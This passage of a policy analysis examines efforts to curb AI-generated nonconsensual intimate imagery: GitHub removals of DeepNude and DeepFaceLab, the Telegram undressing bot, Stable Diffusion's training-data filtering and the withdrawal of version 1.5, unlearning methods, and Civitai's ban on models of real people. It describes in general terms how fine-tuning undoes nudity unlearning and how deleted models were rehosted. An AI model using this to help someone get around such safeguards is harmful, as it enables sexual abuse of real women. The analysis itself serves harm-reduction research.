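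Some of that work ended up on GitHub, where one repository offered an unfinished reconstruction of DeepNude and another held the core algorithm without the user interface. GitHub removed such copies in early July under its ban on "sexually obscene" content. Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude* (2019) reproduces the ban, which prohibited users from posting pornography. The ban was an awkward fit for software, because the code itself contains no pornography and only produces it when someone runs it.

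A week later, Alptraum (2019) noted in *The Scariest Thing About DeepNude Wasn’t the Software* that open-source copies had resurfaced on GitHub. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, complained to GitHub in April 2023 and again a year later. In its second letter, *GitHub on 2024 Dirty Dozen List* (2024), NCOSE counted 68 "nudification" repositories in February 2024, up from 54 the previous May. It calls this a 20 percent increase, but its figures give 26 percent. It also found the original DeepNude code still online.

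These reappearing copies show that the code was available, but not how many people used it. NCOSE's first count was the number of results for a GitHub search, and only some of those repositories contained the original code. NCOSE also reports more than 4,000 forks, which are copies that GitHub users make under their own accounts. Forks are slightly better evidence of use, since someone has to choose to make one. But a fork can sit unused for years, and the count excludes anyone who downloads the code without forking it.

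### The Telegram bot

On 11 July 2019, two days after the press reported GitHub's removals, an undressing bot launched on the messaging app Telegram. A user sent it a photo of a woman and received a fake nude. The operators' servers generated the images, so users needed only a phone. The service was free, but users could buy credits for about $1.50 to remove watermarks and skip the queue.

By the end of July 2020, Ajder and colleagues had counted 104,852 of the bot's images on two public channels. Their summary presents this as the number of women targeted, which assumes one image per woman. The true number could be lower if users posted several pictures of the same person, or much higher because the count leaves out images that users kept or shared privately. Sensity later said that the number of people targeted might be "more than 680,000", as Rappler reported. The second estimate is more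 than six times the first, so both are rough guides to the scale at best.

The bot was plausibly a descendant of DeepNude, given the timing and how similar the two tools were, but nobody has shown that it was. Ajder and colleagues wrote that it "likely" ran an open-source version of the program, but they published no comparison of the code or the images. Others stated the link without qualification. Sensity's summary of *Automating Image Abuse* (2020) called the bot "an evolution" of DeepNude, and NCOSE told GitHub in 2023 that the bot's source code had been on its site. Even if the bot did run DeepNude code, its operators could have taken that code from any of the 95,000 downloads or from a file-sharing site.

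It is also doubtful that the bot's users were mainly people who had lost access to DeepNude. In a poll of more than 7,200 users on the bot's main channel, 70 percent said they came from Russia or other former Soviet countries. Another poll suggested that many had heard of the bot through the Russian social network VK, where accounts advertised it. A free service on a phone could attract many people who would not have paid $50 for a desktop program. The withdrawal and the removals failed to prevent a popular successor, but they may not have caused its growth, and somebody could have built the same bot even if DeepNude had stayed on sale.

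### How face-swap developers saw their responsibility

Developers of face-swap software mostly doubted that anyone could control it. Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed 11 developers, moderators and users of one such project on GitHub for *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022). The project's code descended from an algorithm an anonymous user had posted on the original Reddit deepfake forum. The researchers chose the project because it had taken an unusually public stand against nonconsensual pornography, so its members were probably more scrupulous than most.

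Many of them pointed to the project's licence, the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run, change and republish the code for any purpose. One leader said that this left them with very limited control. Widder and colleagues observe that he had helped to choose the licence himself. By the time of the interviews, though, the licence was practically impossible to change, because that would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors.

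The leaders had considered a filter to block pornographic images and decided against it. They argued that anyone could read the code and remove the filter, and that users would then move to the altered version, whose community might have no rules. Others said that rival programs would replace theirs if it disappeared. Still others compared the software to paint or Photoshop and held users responsible for what they made with it.

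One participant disagreed about the filter. He said people who want to make abusive pornography mostly aren't interested in how the software works, so a restriction would stop many of them even if good programmers could remove it. The leaders relied on much the same reasoning when they banned people who asked for help with pornography. One said, "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you." Refusing support only stops people who need it, but if there are enough of them, a filter or a takedown should deter some of them too.

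The refusal had limits. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography. He tried not to look, because the reports helped him fix bugs. Another leader acknowledged that people who planned to use the program this way would not mention it.

In earlier research that Widder and colleagues cite, Winter and Salter studied posts on Reddit and GitHub and found a similar tension between moderation and the open-source ethos. They recommended that researchers study the code and programmers behind deepfakes as well as the finished deepfakes.

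Outside pressure changed how the project was run. Before the interviews, GitHub had put the repository behind a login page, Google had dropped the project from its search results, and Discord had banned some of its members. One leader said the project's public statements were a response to this treatment. He also worked with GitHub to clear pornographic images from old discussion threads, and adopted a code of conduct as a condition for removing the login page. This is some of the best evidence that GitHub can influence developers without deleting their code, though it comes from the developers' own accounts. It concerns what they permitted in their community and doesn't measure whether people made fewer abusive videos.

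The leaders also thought they had been singled out. A rival project linked straight to a pornography site for technical support and apparently faced no such restrictions. Widder and colleagues don't name the rival, but the description fits DeepFaceLab.

### DeepFaceLab and the 2024 rule

DeepFaceLab was far more popular than any DeepNude copy. When NCOSE first complained in April 2023, users had starred (bookmarked) the repository more than 38,000 times and forked it more than 8,700 times. NCOSE claimed that the program was used to make about 95 percent of deepfake videos, but that figure comes from the program's developers. NCOSE had better evidence that GitHub sent users to MrDeepFakes. DeepFaceLab's page directed beginners there for instructions, and GitHub was among the ten sites that referred the most visitors to MrDeepFakes in early 2023.

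The same software had lawful uses. The artist behind the popular Tom Cruise deepfakes used DeepFaceLab and linked to it under a video about his methods. Motherboard pointed out that this put his work two clicks away from the main forum for nonconsensual pornography. GitHub could not remove the code for people making such pornography without also removing it for lawful users.

On 18 April 2024, GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) put forward a ban on projects that are "designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the making of NCII or disinformation. Eight days earlier, NCOSE had published its annual list of companies it accuses of enabling exploitation, and it takes credit for the change in *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*. NCOSE may deserve some credit, but GitHub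 gave other reasons, including the coming elections, several prominent deepfake cases and a wave of proposed laws.

GitHub modelled the rule on its malware policy, which allows code that security researchers can study but bans projects that people are using in active attacks. During the public comment period, one user objected that Stable Diffusion would be exempt even though people commonly make deepfakes with it. Another asked what would happen if a developer advertised a tool as something else. A GitHub employee replied in the discussion, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, that general-purpose tools would stay. The aim was to limit the supply of "tools configured for harm to a mass audience". The rule now in force also covers child abuse material and violent extremist propaganda. Moderators may consider a project's setup, marketing, instructions and links, as well as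 the support its maintainers offer.

Two projects with nearly identical code can therefore get different treatment. That is a weakness if the goal is to make face-swapping unavailable, but it makes more sense if the goal is to keep beginners from finding a ready-made tool with instructions for abuse.

In an early case, DeepFaceLab's maintainer wrote that GitHub was going to remove the repository in three days. A GitHub employee replied that the company wanted the project to stay public, with a few changes. The maintainer then reported that GitHub support had told him to delete his links to MrDeepFakes. He protested that the links led only to the site's forum, where members discussed technique, and called the policy a witch hunt.

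He also said that he had spent several years on a new face-replacement method and would now give it only to "VIP customers". The comment was angry, and there is no evidence of whether he followed through. If he did, fewer people got the tool, but paying customers could use it out of public view, and researchers who build deepfake detectors could not study it.

Accounts conflict on whether GitHub removed DeepFaceLab. In October 2024, NCOSE's *An Ecosystem of Exploitation* listed it among the repositories that had disappeared from GitHub because of the rule. But Ars Technica (2025) reported in May that the repository was still there. It had been archived "in November", so nobody could edit it but anyone could still copy it. NCOSE's letter of April 2024 dates the archiving to 9 November 2023, before GitHub proposed the rule. Perhaps the maintainer archived the project twice, or GitHub removed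 it temporarily. Either way, the code was available a year after the rule took effect, so NCOSE's claim of a removal is at best incomplete.

NCOSE says that GitHub removed several other repositories but does not name or count them. General face-swap projects survived. An undated listing by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, shows one with about 54,000 stars and 13,400 forks, and its developers had updated it nine days before the listing. Another listed project has about 76,000 stars and works from a single picture of the target.

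### What a removal leaves and what it takes away

Source code is hard to withdraw because so many people have copies. GitHub can delete a repository and, if it looks for them, the forks. NCOSE wrote in 2023 that GitHub had reportedly banned every copy of DeepNude, but that hundreds were still on the site. GitHub can't delete the copies on people's own computers, and anyone who has one can upload it again. An open licence also gives them permission to republish the code, so the original developers can't easily use copyright to stop them. Widder and colleagues interviewed one person who recalled that GitHub's removal of a program popular with music pirates had only spread its code more widely.

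A surviving copy is still less useful than a live project. These programs depend on other software and on graphics cards that keep changing, so a copy that nobody maintains gradually stops working on new machines. Once a repository is gone or frozen, users have no shared place to report faults and no official version with the fixes. They also have to find a copy, which is harder if search engines leave it out, and then judge whether a stranger has tampered with it, which is a real risk. Another interviewee described a closed-source face-swap app whose maker had hidden a program in it that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers.

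Instructions may matter even more than updates. After MrDeepFakes closed, beginners could still download DeepFaceLab but had lost the official place to learn it, while people who already knew how to use it lost very little.

GitHub's removals mattered more when the software was hard to use. Kamachee and colleagues describe the tools available before 2022 as slow, inconsistent or difficult to use without skill, and the image generators that followed as much easier to use. A person who couldn't get DeepFaceLab to work in 2025 could use one of these generators or a commercial undressing site instead. These alternatives also make it hard to judge the effect of GitHub's removals from later trends. Fake nudes became far more common after 2022, but this would have happened even if GitHub had deleted every copy of DeepNude in 2019.

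People without the skill can also pay someone who has it. Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman, in *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, found 593 listings for sexual AI content on a large freelance site that forbids it. About 83 percent offered face swaps, custom models or other features that could produce deepfakes, although only 1.4 percent required photos of a real person. Three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. The researchers wanted to know whether enforcement elsewhere had pushed such services onto the site, but a joining date does not show where a seller worked before. Many may be newcomers who started because the tools had become good enough to sell.

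## Stable Diffusion: filtering the base model and withdrawing an old version

GitHub removed finished tools, but people could build new ones from any capable image model. A developer can act earlier by keeping nudity out of the base model's training data. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, three months after the first version came out. Civitai has very little sexual content made with 2.0, and Kamachee and colleagues call this a "notable empirical success story". But the old version stayed available, so people who wanted sexual images could still use it. When the company Runway deleted the most popular old version from its own page in 2024, a copy was available within nine days.

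### What Stability AI changed

The 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, a huge index of captioned web images that included pornography and, as the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported in December 2023, links to child sexual abuse material. In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) gave harmful prompts to ten popular Stable Diffusion models and found no refusals.

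Stability AI trained version 2.0 on a subset of the same index, after removing adult content with a classifier (*Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*). Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said the aim was to prevent images of child abuse. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote in a message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. (NSFW, "not safe for work", here means sexual.) A model that can draw both can combine them, so he chose to remove the sexual images. Researchers have since tested the other option, removing images of children from the training data. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that this offers only limited protection and that people can get around it.

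Mostaque never claimed the change was permanent. He compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base and told critics they could add sexual content themselves by fine-tuning.

Besides the filter, version 2.0 had a new text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers that guide the picture. Mostaque said the old encoder, made by OpenAI, had learned from "loads of celebrities and artists" and the new one had not. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reported that users found it harder to imitate celebrities or artists with the new version.

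The filter also removed many harmless pictures. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made good pictures of people harder to get. Version 2.1, released weeks after 2.0, therefore used a looser filter. The classifier gives each image a probability of being unsafe, and the company had originally set the limit at 0.1. The model's description on a Microsoft site, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, lists 55,000 more training steps at that limit and then 155,000 at 0.98, which excludes only images rated almost certainly unsafe. The label "2.x" thus covers both a strictly filtered model and a successor whose later training data may have included a good deal of borderline material.

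### The gap on Civitai

Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for images made with each version, using three sexual search terms. They also counted the modified models with a sexual tag and compared them with those without one.

| | 1.x | 2.x | SDXL (July 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits for the three search terms | at least 179,345 | 128 | over 300,000 |
| Models with a sexual tag | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
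| Sexual models per non-sexual model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Non-sexual models (calculated from the two rows above) | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 27,600 |

The search counts are approximate. Civitai stops counting at 100,000 results, and one of the 1.x searches and apparently all three SDXL searches reached that limit. An image can also be counted more than once if it matches several terms. Neither problem could account for a gap this large, but together they make the comparison between 1.x and SDXL unreliable.

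A more serious limit is that the counts cover all sexual content, including cartoons and images of people who don't exist. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model popular for sexual images in general is also popular for NCII, because searching for NCII itself would raise legal and ethical problems. This assumption is reasonable for a rough ranking of models, but it doesn't give the number of abusive images.

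The bottom row of the table complicates the success story, because it shows that people made few models of any kind from 2.x. The gap in sexual models splits into two parts:

37,075 / 186 ≈ 199 ≈ 81 × 2.45

Version 1.x has about 199 times as many sexual models as 2.x, but it also has about 81 times as many non-sexual ones. Sexual models are also a smaller share of those made from 2.x, which accounts for the remaining factor of 2.45. If people had favoured sexual content as much when modifying 2.x as they did with 1.x, 2.x would have about 456 sexual models instead of 186, still far fewer than 1.x.

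The filter could also explain much of the factor of 81 if it drove people away from 2.x altogether. One Reddit user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues wrote that 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". Another said that 2.0 did badly at celebrities, artists and sexual content, and Mostaque blamed the encoder for the problems with celebrities and artists. People who wanted ordinary portraits also had reason to avoid 2.x. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in architecture and community preferences may have contributed, and their counts can't separate these causes.

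### How much ability the filter removed

Laboratory tests measure the filter's effect on the model more directly, since they don't depend on which version people liked. Most use a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) generated ten images for each prompt and ran them through two automatic classifiers. On the sexual prompts, the classifiers flagged 35 percent of images from version 1.4 and 29 percent from 2.0. The drop was much larger, from 36 to 12 percent, on neutral prompts that paired a nationality with the word "body", so the filter apparently reduced unrequested nudity more than requested nudity.

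*Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reported a similar result for version 2.1. A detector found 376 nude body parts in images from version 1.4 and 197 in images from version 2.1, a fall of 48 percent.

The number of flagged images or body parts fell by between a sixth and two-thirds, depending on the prompts, while Civitai has 99.5 percent fewer sexual models for 2.x than for 1.x. A reduced ability to generate nudity can't easily explain a difference that big on its own. But a detector registers whether nudity appears, not whether it looks convincing, so users may have found 2.x's bodies too poor to bother with even when a detector would have counted them as nude.

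### Staying with the old version

People who avoided 2.x, for whatever reason, could stay with 1.x or, from July 2023, switch to SDXL. The low use of 2.x may therefore be displacement between models, though an unusual kind because most users never had to switch.

The filter achieved a net reduction only if people made fewer sexual images across all versions than they would have if 2.0 had been unfiltered. The Civitai counts are running totals, so they can't show this. Monthly uploads between November 2022 and July 2023 would be more useful, because they could show whether growth slowed while the newest base model was a poor choice for sexual content. The filter may have delayed an improvement in image quality for those eight months, which could have reduced harm a little if better images would have attracted more people, but there is no evidence either way.

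The comparison shows that few people retrained 2.x while an easier option existed, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would have done without that option. If 2.x had been the only open image generator, far more people who modify models would have had a reason to train it to generate nudity, and one good modified version would have been enough for everyone else, who could download it. Filtering the base model therefore keeps nudity harder for casual users to generate only if hubs also refuse to host the files that undo the filtering.

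SDXL is weaker evidence than it looks. Its technical report gave no details about sexual content in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI went back to including such content after the backlash, citing the sharp rise in sexual use. That reasoning is partly circular, because the training data is also supposed to explain the rise. In IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), a company spokesperson instead claimed that the models after 1.5 had "robust safeguards" against child abuse material, including filtered training data. Both accounts could be true if the filter was as loose as the final one for 2.1.

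### Runway deletes version 1.5

If people avoided 2.x because they still had 1.x, withdrawing 1.x was the obvious next step. Thiel proposed this in December 2023, telling Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download". His report had called one old version the most popular model for generating explicit imagery.

Runway created that version, 1.5, using computing power paid for by Stability AI. Stability AI had previously asked Hugging Face, which hosted the model, to remove it as a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property, but then withdrew the request, as Hugging Face staff recorded in *Legal issue(s)*.

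By August 2024, version 1.5 was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with more than six million downloads in a month, according to IEEE Spectrum. The article's writers had been asking the companies involved why it was still available. On 29 August, Runway deleted its page for the model. The writers thought their questions had prompted the deletion. Runway's statement, quoted in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, instead described a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that it no longer maintained. Hugging Face told IEEE Spectrum that it had not removed the model.

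The deletion removed version 1.5 from only one of several sources. Civitai still offered it and hundreds of models derived from it, and told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove version 1.5 only if there was evidence of misuse.

Hugging Face itself also lists a copy of version 1.5, under a community account that describes its contents as deprecated Stable Diffusion models. The copy was last updated on 7 September 2024, nine days after the deletion, so it may have been uploaded even sooner.

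Many programs fetched files from Runway's page and stopped working when it disappeared, so much of the demand for a replacement came from ordinary software maintenance. Dhruv Nair, a developer of a widely used library for image models, advised people to point their programs to another copy. A Hugging Face employee with the username hysts did so for one app, in a code change called *Change model repo id*. Nobody needed to hide these copies, because Runway had presented the deletion as routine cleanup and Hugging Face had not banned the model.

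It is unclear whether use fell. In November 2025, the listing showed a figure of 2.36 million for the community copy, apparently its downloads over the previous month, which is about 60 percent below the six million before the deletion. But 15 months had passed, and people were probably leaving a model from 2022 for newer ones anyway. The figure also leaves out other copies on Hugging Face, downloads from Civitai and files that people had already saved. Downloads are also a poor measure of misuse, since many are made by programs fetching the model for harmless purposes. A comparison with another ageing image model over the same months could partly separate the effect of the deletion from the general decline, but nobody seems to have published one.

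### Filtering in open video models

Open video models are a newer and less encouraging test of filtering. Wan 2.x, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has become the leading open tool for making sexual videos. Yet Alibaba states in its technical report that it scored all its training data for sexual content and filtered out what was inappropriate. The report gives no further details, and Alibaba did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for them.

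The researchers compared ten families of open video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the month before October 2025. They searched for the models' names on three general and three sexual Reddit forums, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models. They then divided each family's share of the sexual results by its share of the other results, so a ratio above 1 means the family is more prominent in sexual content than elsewhere. Wan had 40 percent of the hits on the sexual forums and 16 percent on the general ones, a ratio of about 2.5.

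| Model | What the developer reported doing about sexual content | Ratio on Reddit | Ratio on Civitai and the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | Filtered training data, no details | 2.54 | 1.50 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Licence terms only | 1.90 | 0.89 |
| HunyuanVideo | Licence terms only | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| CogVideoX | Filtering and tests, no details | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| LTX-Video | Nothing | 0.04 | 2.33 |
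| Mochi 1 | Nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These six models show no clear link between reported filtering and sexual use. Wan's developer reported filtering and Mochi's did not, but Wan ranks at the top on Reddit and Mochi near the bottom. The measure is also unreliable, since LTX-Video has one of the lowest ratios on Reddit and the highest on Civitai. Some model names are ordinary words, so a search for "mochi" may well return models unrelated to Mochi 1, which would understate its sexual use.

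Wan's dominance may mostly reflect its general popularity. Among finished videos on Civitai, it accounts for 94 percent of the sexual ones and 91 percent of the rest. By contrast, people hardly used Stable Diffusion 2.x for anything. The two cases suggest that people choose the best model available and then adapt it, whether or not the developer filtered its data. Civitai has thousands of adapters that make video models better at sexual content or other specialised tasks.

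Alibaba's filter may have been weak, which is how Kamachee and colleagues interpret the evidence. Popularity figures can't distinguish a weak filter from a good one that fine-tuning undid. That would require testing the original Wan model on sexual prompts.

### Safeguards that resist retraining

Developers can also train a model normally and remove an ability afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) is an early example. Its method retrains Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that words such as "naked" lead to pictures of clothed people. To protect everything else the model can do, it adds a penalty for changing the weights:

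penalty = λ × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² / 2

Here θᵢ* is the original value of a weight and θᵢ is its new value. Fᵢ is large for weights that matter to the model's existing abilities, so changing those weights adds more to the penalty. λ sets the penalty's overall strength. The method also trains the model on other pictures so that it doesn't forget how to make them.

It worked well on individual people. When prompts named Brad Pitt, a celebrity detector's average confidence that the face was his fell from 0.61 to 0.08. Nudity was harder to remove because many prompts can lead to it indirectly, such as those that name an artist known for nudes.

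Later methods do better on nudity. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* cut the detector's count for version 1.4 from 376 to 22, compared with 197 for the filtered version 2.1. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) cut it from 646 to 15. The two papers started from different counts for the same model, so their results aren't directly comparable. On these prompts, removing nudity after training clearly works better than Stability AI's filtering.

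But those tests use the model as released, and anyone with the weights can train it again. Kamachee and colleagues describe most unlearning methods as brittle, because a small amount of fine-tuning can bring back much of what they removed. Some newer methods are designed to make retraining fail. The most promising result Kamachee and colleagues cite is by Abdalla and colleagues (2025), whose models resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images but could still learn from harmless ones. That might stop a hobbyist who trains the model only briefly. Stability AI used far more steps, 155,000, for the looser filter in 2.1, although steps can differ in size and a hobbyist would not need to match a company.

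Few researchers have studied training resistance for image models. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes it as "more nascent" there than for text, and identifies only one earlier method to compare with its own. The comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model with 860 million parameters. Kamachee and colleagues expect the same techniques to work on video models, but most of the tests so far have been on image models.

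Developers of open video models don't appear to use unlearning or protection against retraining. None of the ten that Kamachee and colleagues examined reported either, and none reported testing what its model could do after someone fine-tuned it for sexual content.

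## Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people

A model hub can remove only the adapters that reproduce real people, whereas changing a base model affects everything people later build on it. In May 2025, days after losing its card processor, Civitai banned all models of real people and deleted at least 50,000. By July, users had reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The public supply was much smaller than before and harder to search. Nobody has measured whether people made fewer abusive images as a result.

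### The hub before the ban

Civitai launched in November 2022. By November 2024, it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Besides downloading files, users could train adapters on the site, generate pictures with other people's adapters, post the results, and tip each other in Buzz, a virtual currency that cost a dollar per thousand.

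By the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged as celebrities, according to Hawkins and colleagues. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 times each. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux, a more capable open image generator, came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Wagner and Cetinic got a similar total in January 2025 using a separate marker for real people in the site's records, which they found on 33,804 adapters, or 15.27 percent of the site's adapters.

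Nearly all of these models depicted women. Hawkins and colleagues labelled about 2,080 models of real people by hand, mostly from Civitai and some from Hugging Face, and found that 96 percent depicted women. Of the hundred most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to identify the subjects and kept only the cases where the answers largely agreed, which left 8,243 people. Actors were the most common, and among women, adult performers came second. Others were barely public figures, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

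Civitai's rules at the time prohibited sexual pictures of real people but not the models that could make them. An uploader could comply by choosing non-sexual sample pictures. At most 123 of the 34,439 celebrity models had an explicitly sexual tag, although almost 5,000 were tagged "sexy".

The tags are weak evidence of how people used the models, because the abuse happened off Civitai. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes people downloading a model of a person and a second model of a particular sex act. They combined the two on their own computers or on rented ones, then posted the results to porn sites, Telegram and social media. A ban on models of real people removes only the first model. One of the most popular adapters on Civitai in January 2025, with 363,060 downloads, had a name that referred to undressing. Such a ban would not cover it because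 it depicted nobody in particular.

A small group of people supplied most of the models. Hawkins and colleagues counted 2,804 uploaders, one of whom posted 975 models. Half of the uploaders posted only one model each, and these made up 4 percent of the total. Deterring only these casual uploaders would therefore hardly reduce the supply.

People also made models that they didn't publish. Civitai reported that its users trained 446,000 adapters with its tools in 2024 (cited by Kamachee and colleagues). That is twice the number of adapters in the public catalogue in January 2025, so at least half of those trained weren't in the catalogue. Many were presumably failed attempts, and others were for private use. It is unclear how many depicted real people.

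### Paid requests for real people

In October 2023, Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users who couldn't find the model they wanted post a public request and offer a reward in Buzz for the best entry. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many early requests were for celebrities and influencers, and that at least one was for a private person with no significant presence online.

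Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of these requests, covering October 2023 to January 2025. About 62 percent asked for an adapter. The researchers confirmed that 323 requests, or 7 percent, targeted real people. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Most targets were actors, followed by influencers and adult performers.

Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly sexual. The researchers may have missed some because the language model they used for sorting rejected very explicit pictures, so they had only titles and descriptions for those requests. A requester could also supply modest examples and later use the resulting adapter to make nudes.

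Demand was fairly widely spread among requesters. The most active fifth posted 56 percent of the requests for real people, compared with 53 percent of non-sexual requests and 49 percent of sexual ones. Banning those requesters would have left 44 percent of the requests for real people.

Civitai put a notice on about 270 of these 323 pages, stating that only non-sexual, noncommercial pictures were allowed and that the person depicted could ask for removal. Either the site's software or the requesters had therefore identified most of these requests as involving real people. The notice appeared on 85.6 percent of the non-sexual requests but on only 58.3 percent of the sexual ones, where it mattered most, though that second figure is based on a small sample (14 of 24 pages).

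In August 2024, Civitai banned paid requests for content depicting real people. Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued, and some were still on the site when the researchers wrote their paper. But Civitai evidently could keep a category of model off the site when it tried. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make photorealistic images of children, and Civitai had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models made for child abuse imagery and removing five to ten such models a month.

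### Payment companies and the ban

Civitai had made earlier changes after press coverage, but they left obvious gaps. When 404 Media tested a new filter on the site's image generator, the filter blocked sexual prompts naming some celebrities, but the generator still produced sexual images of others.

Pressure from payment companies had more effect. In spring 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content, stopped people from earning money on content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The card processor cut Civitai off anyway, and from 23 May users could no longer buy Buzz or start new memberships by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

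Civitai announced the full ban on 22 May in its *Policy Update* (2025). It covered models and images of any real person, famous or private, even if the pictures were innocuous. It also covered fan art of a film character if the art showed the actor who played the part. The company called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to complete the change that week. It also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed a few days earlier, and the European Union's AI Act. The new laws may well have influenced the decision, but the payment companies set the deadline.

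Civitai suggested that models of real people might return once the industry had a way to verify consent. The paid requests show why verification is difficult. Ghosh and colleagues found three requesters who claimed to be the person depicted. A fourth said the pictures showed the requester's wife, but only after other users questioned the ethics of the request. The women had no way to confirm or deny these claims on the site.

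Uploaders had a short time to retrieve their models. Other users had started an archive earlier in May, when the payment trouble became public, and they worked faster once Civitai announced the ban. By 27 May, their Discord group had more than 100 members. People in a Telegram group for abusive images urged each other to save what they could.

Many models became inaccessible sooner than the archivists expected. One of them told the group that many thousands "cannot be backed up". A prolific maker of abusive images in the Telegram group complained of being badly affected by the removals. Maiberg thought the ban would hamper such people only for a while, because the original creators could upload their models elsewhere. The archivists' complaints suggest that the short notice mattered, and that they could probably have saved far more if Civitai had left everything up for a month.

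### How much of the collection came back

In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* gave the first count of deleted models that were still available. Wagner and Cetinic supplied a list of the deleted models, and the reporter looked them up in an index the archivists had built and found copies of more than 5,000 on Hugging Face.

The figure of 50,000 deletions is higher than the roughly 34,000 models that both research teams had counted a few months earlier, but new uploads probably explain most of the gap. At December's pace of 2,400 new models a month, the total would have reached about 46,000 by the ban. Faster growth, or models without a celebrity tag, could account for the rest.

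5,000 / 50,000 = 10 percent

For every ten models that Civitai deleted, the reporter could find about one copy on Hugging Face. The takedown clearly caused this rise, because each copy matches a deleted original and the people who made the copies were openly responding to the ban. The cause was not clear for the forums that grew around the time MrDeepFakes closed. Civitai's ban scores about −0.1 on Bowers and Johnson's displacement scale, which means that displacement was small compared with the fall on Civitai.

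The 10 percent figure counts only files, and even for files it is close to a minimum. It includes only copies on one host that the archivists had indexed and the reporter could match, so it leaves out rival hubs, private chat groups and the computers of people who had already downloaded the models. The archivists were also still adding models in July, when their group had grown to several hundred members. The only reason the share might be lower is that more than 50,000 models may have been deleted, since that number is also a minimum.

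A tenth of the models could also account for much more than a tenth of the use. The hundred most downloaded celebrity models in the data that Hawkins and colleagues collected were only 0.3 percent of the total, but they had 1.43 million downloads, 9.6 percent of the total. Suppose that the archivists had saved those hundred and picked the rest at random until they had a tenth of the catalogue:

| | Models | Downloads before the ban |
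|---|---|---|
| The hundred most popular | 100 | 1.43 million |
| Others picked at random | 3,344 | 1.31 million |
| Saved in total | 3,444 (10 percent) | 2.74 million (18 percent) |

If the archivists had favoured popular models throughout, the share would be higher still. Archivists in a hurry would naturally start with the most requested models, but popular models may also have been the first to disappear. 404 Media did not publish download figures for the copies it found, so the 18 percent figure is only an illustration.

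Duplicates are another reason for caution. Wagner and Cetinic identified only 8,243 people among the 33,804 adapters, partly because they discarded uncertain cases, but probably also because some people had several adapters each. Someone who wants pictures of one actress needs only one good model of her. If the archivists saved one model per person, 5,000 copies could cover a large share of the people in the original collection.

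The ban therefore helps those people less than the 90 percent fall in files suggests. Earlier downloads, which averaged hundreds per deleted model, reduce the benefit further. Wagner and Cetinic note that such models can persist on users' machines, in private channels and on other platforms.

### What the copies didn't replace

On Civitai, someone could search for a name, look through sample pictures and download a model in about a minute. The copies on Hugging Face had uninformative names, so searching there for a celebrity returned nothing. The archivists' index restored the names and sample pictures, but only for people who knew about it. A regular in the Telegram groups would find the index, but a teenager who had heard of Civitai from a friend probably would not.

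The uninformative names kept casual users away, but they also kept the copies online longer for everyone else. A moderator at Hugging Face who looked at one of these pages couldn't tell whom the model depicted or where it came from. Hugging Face later removed some of the copies, but slowly.

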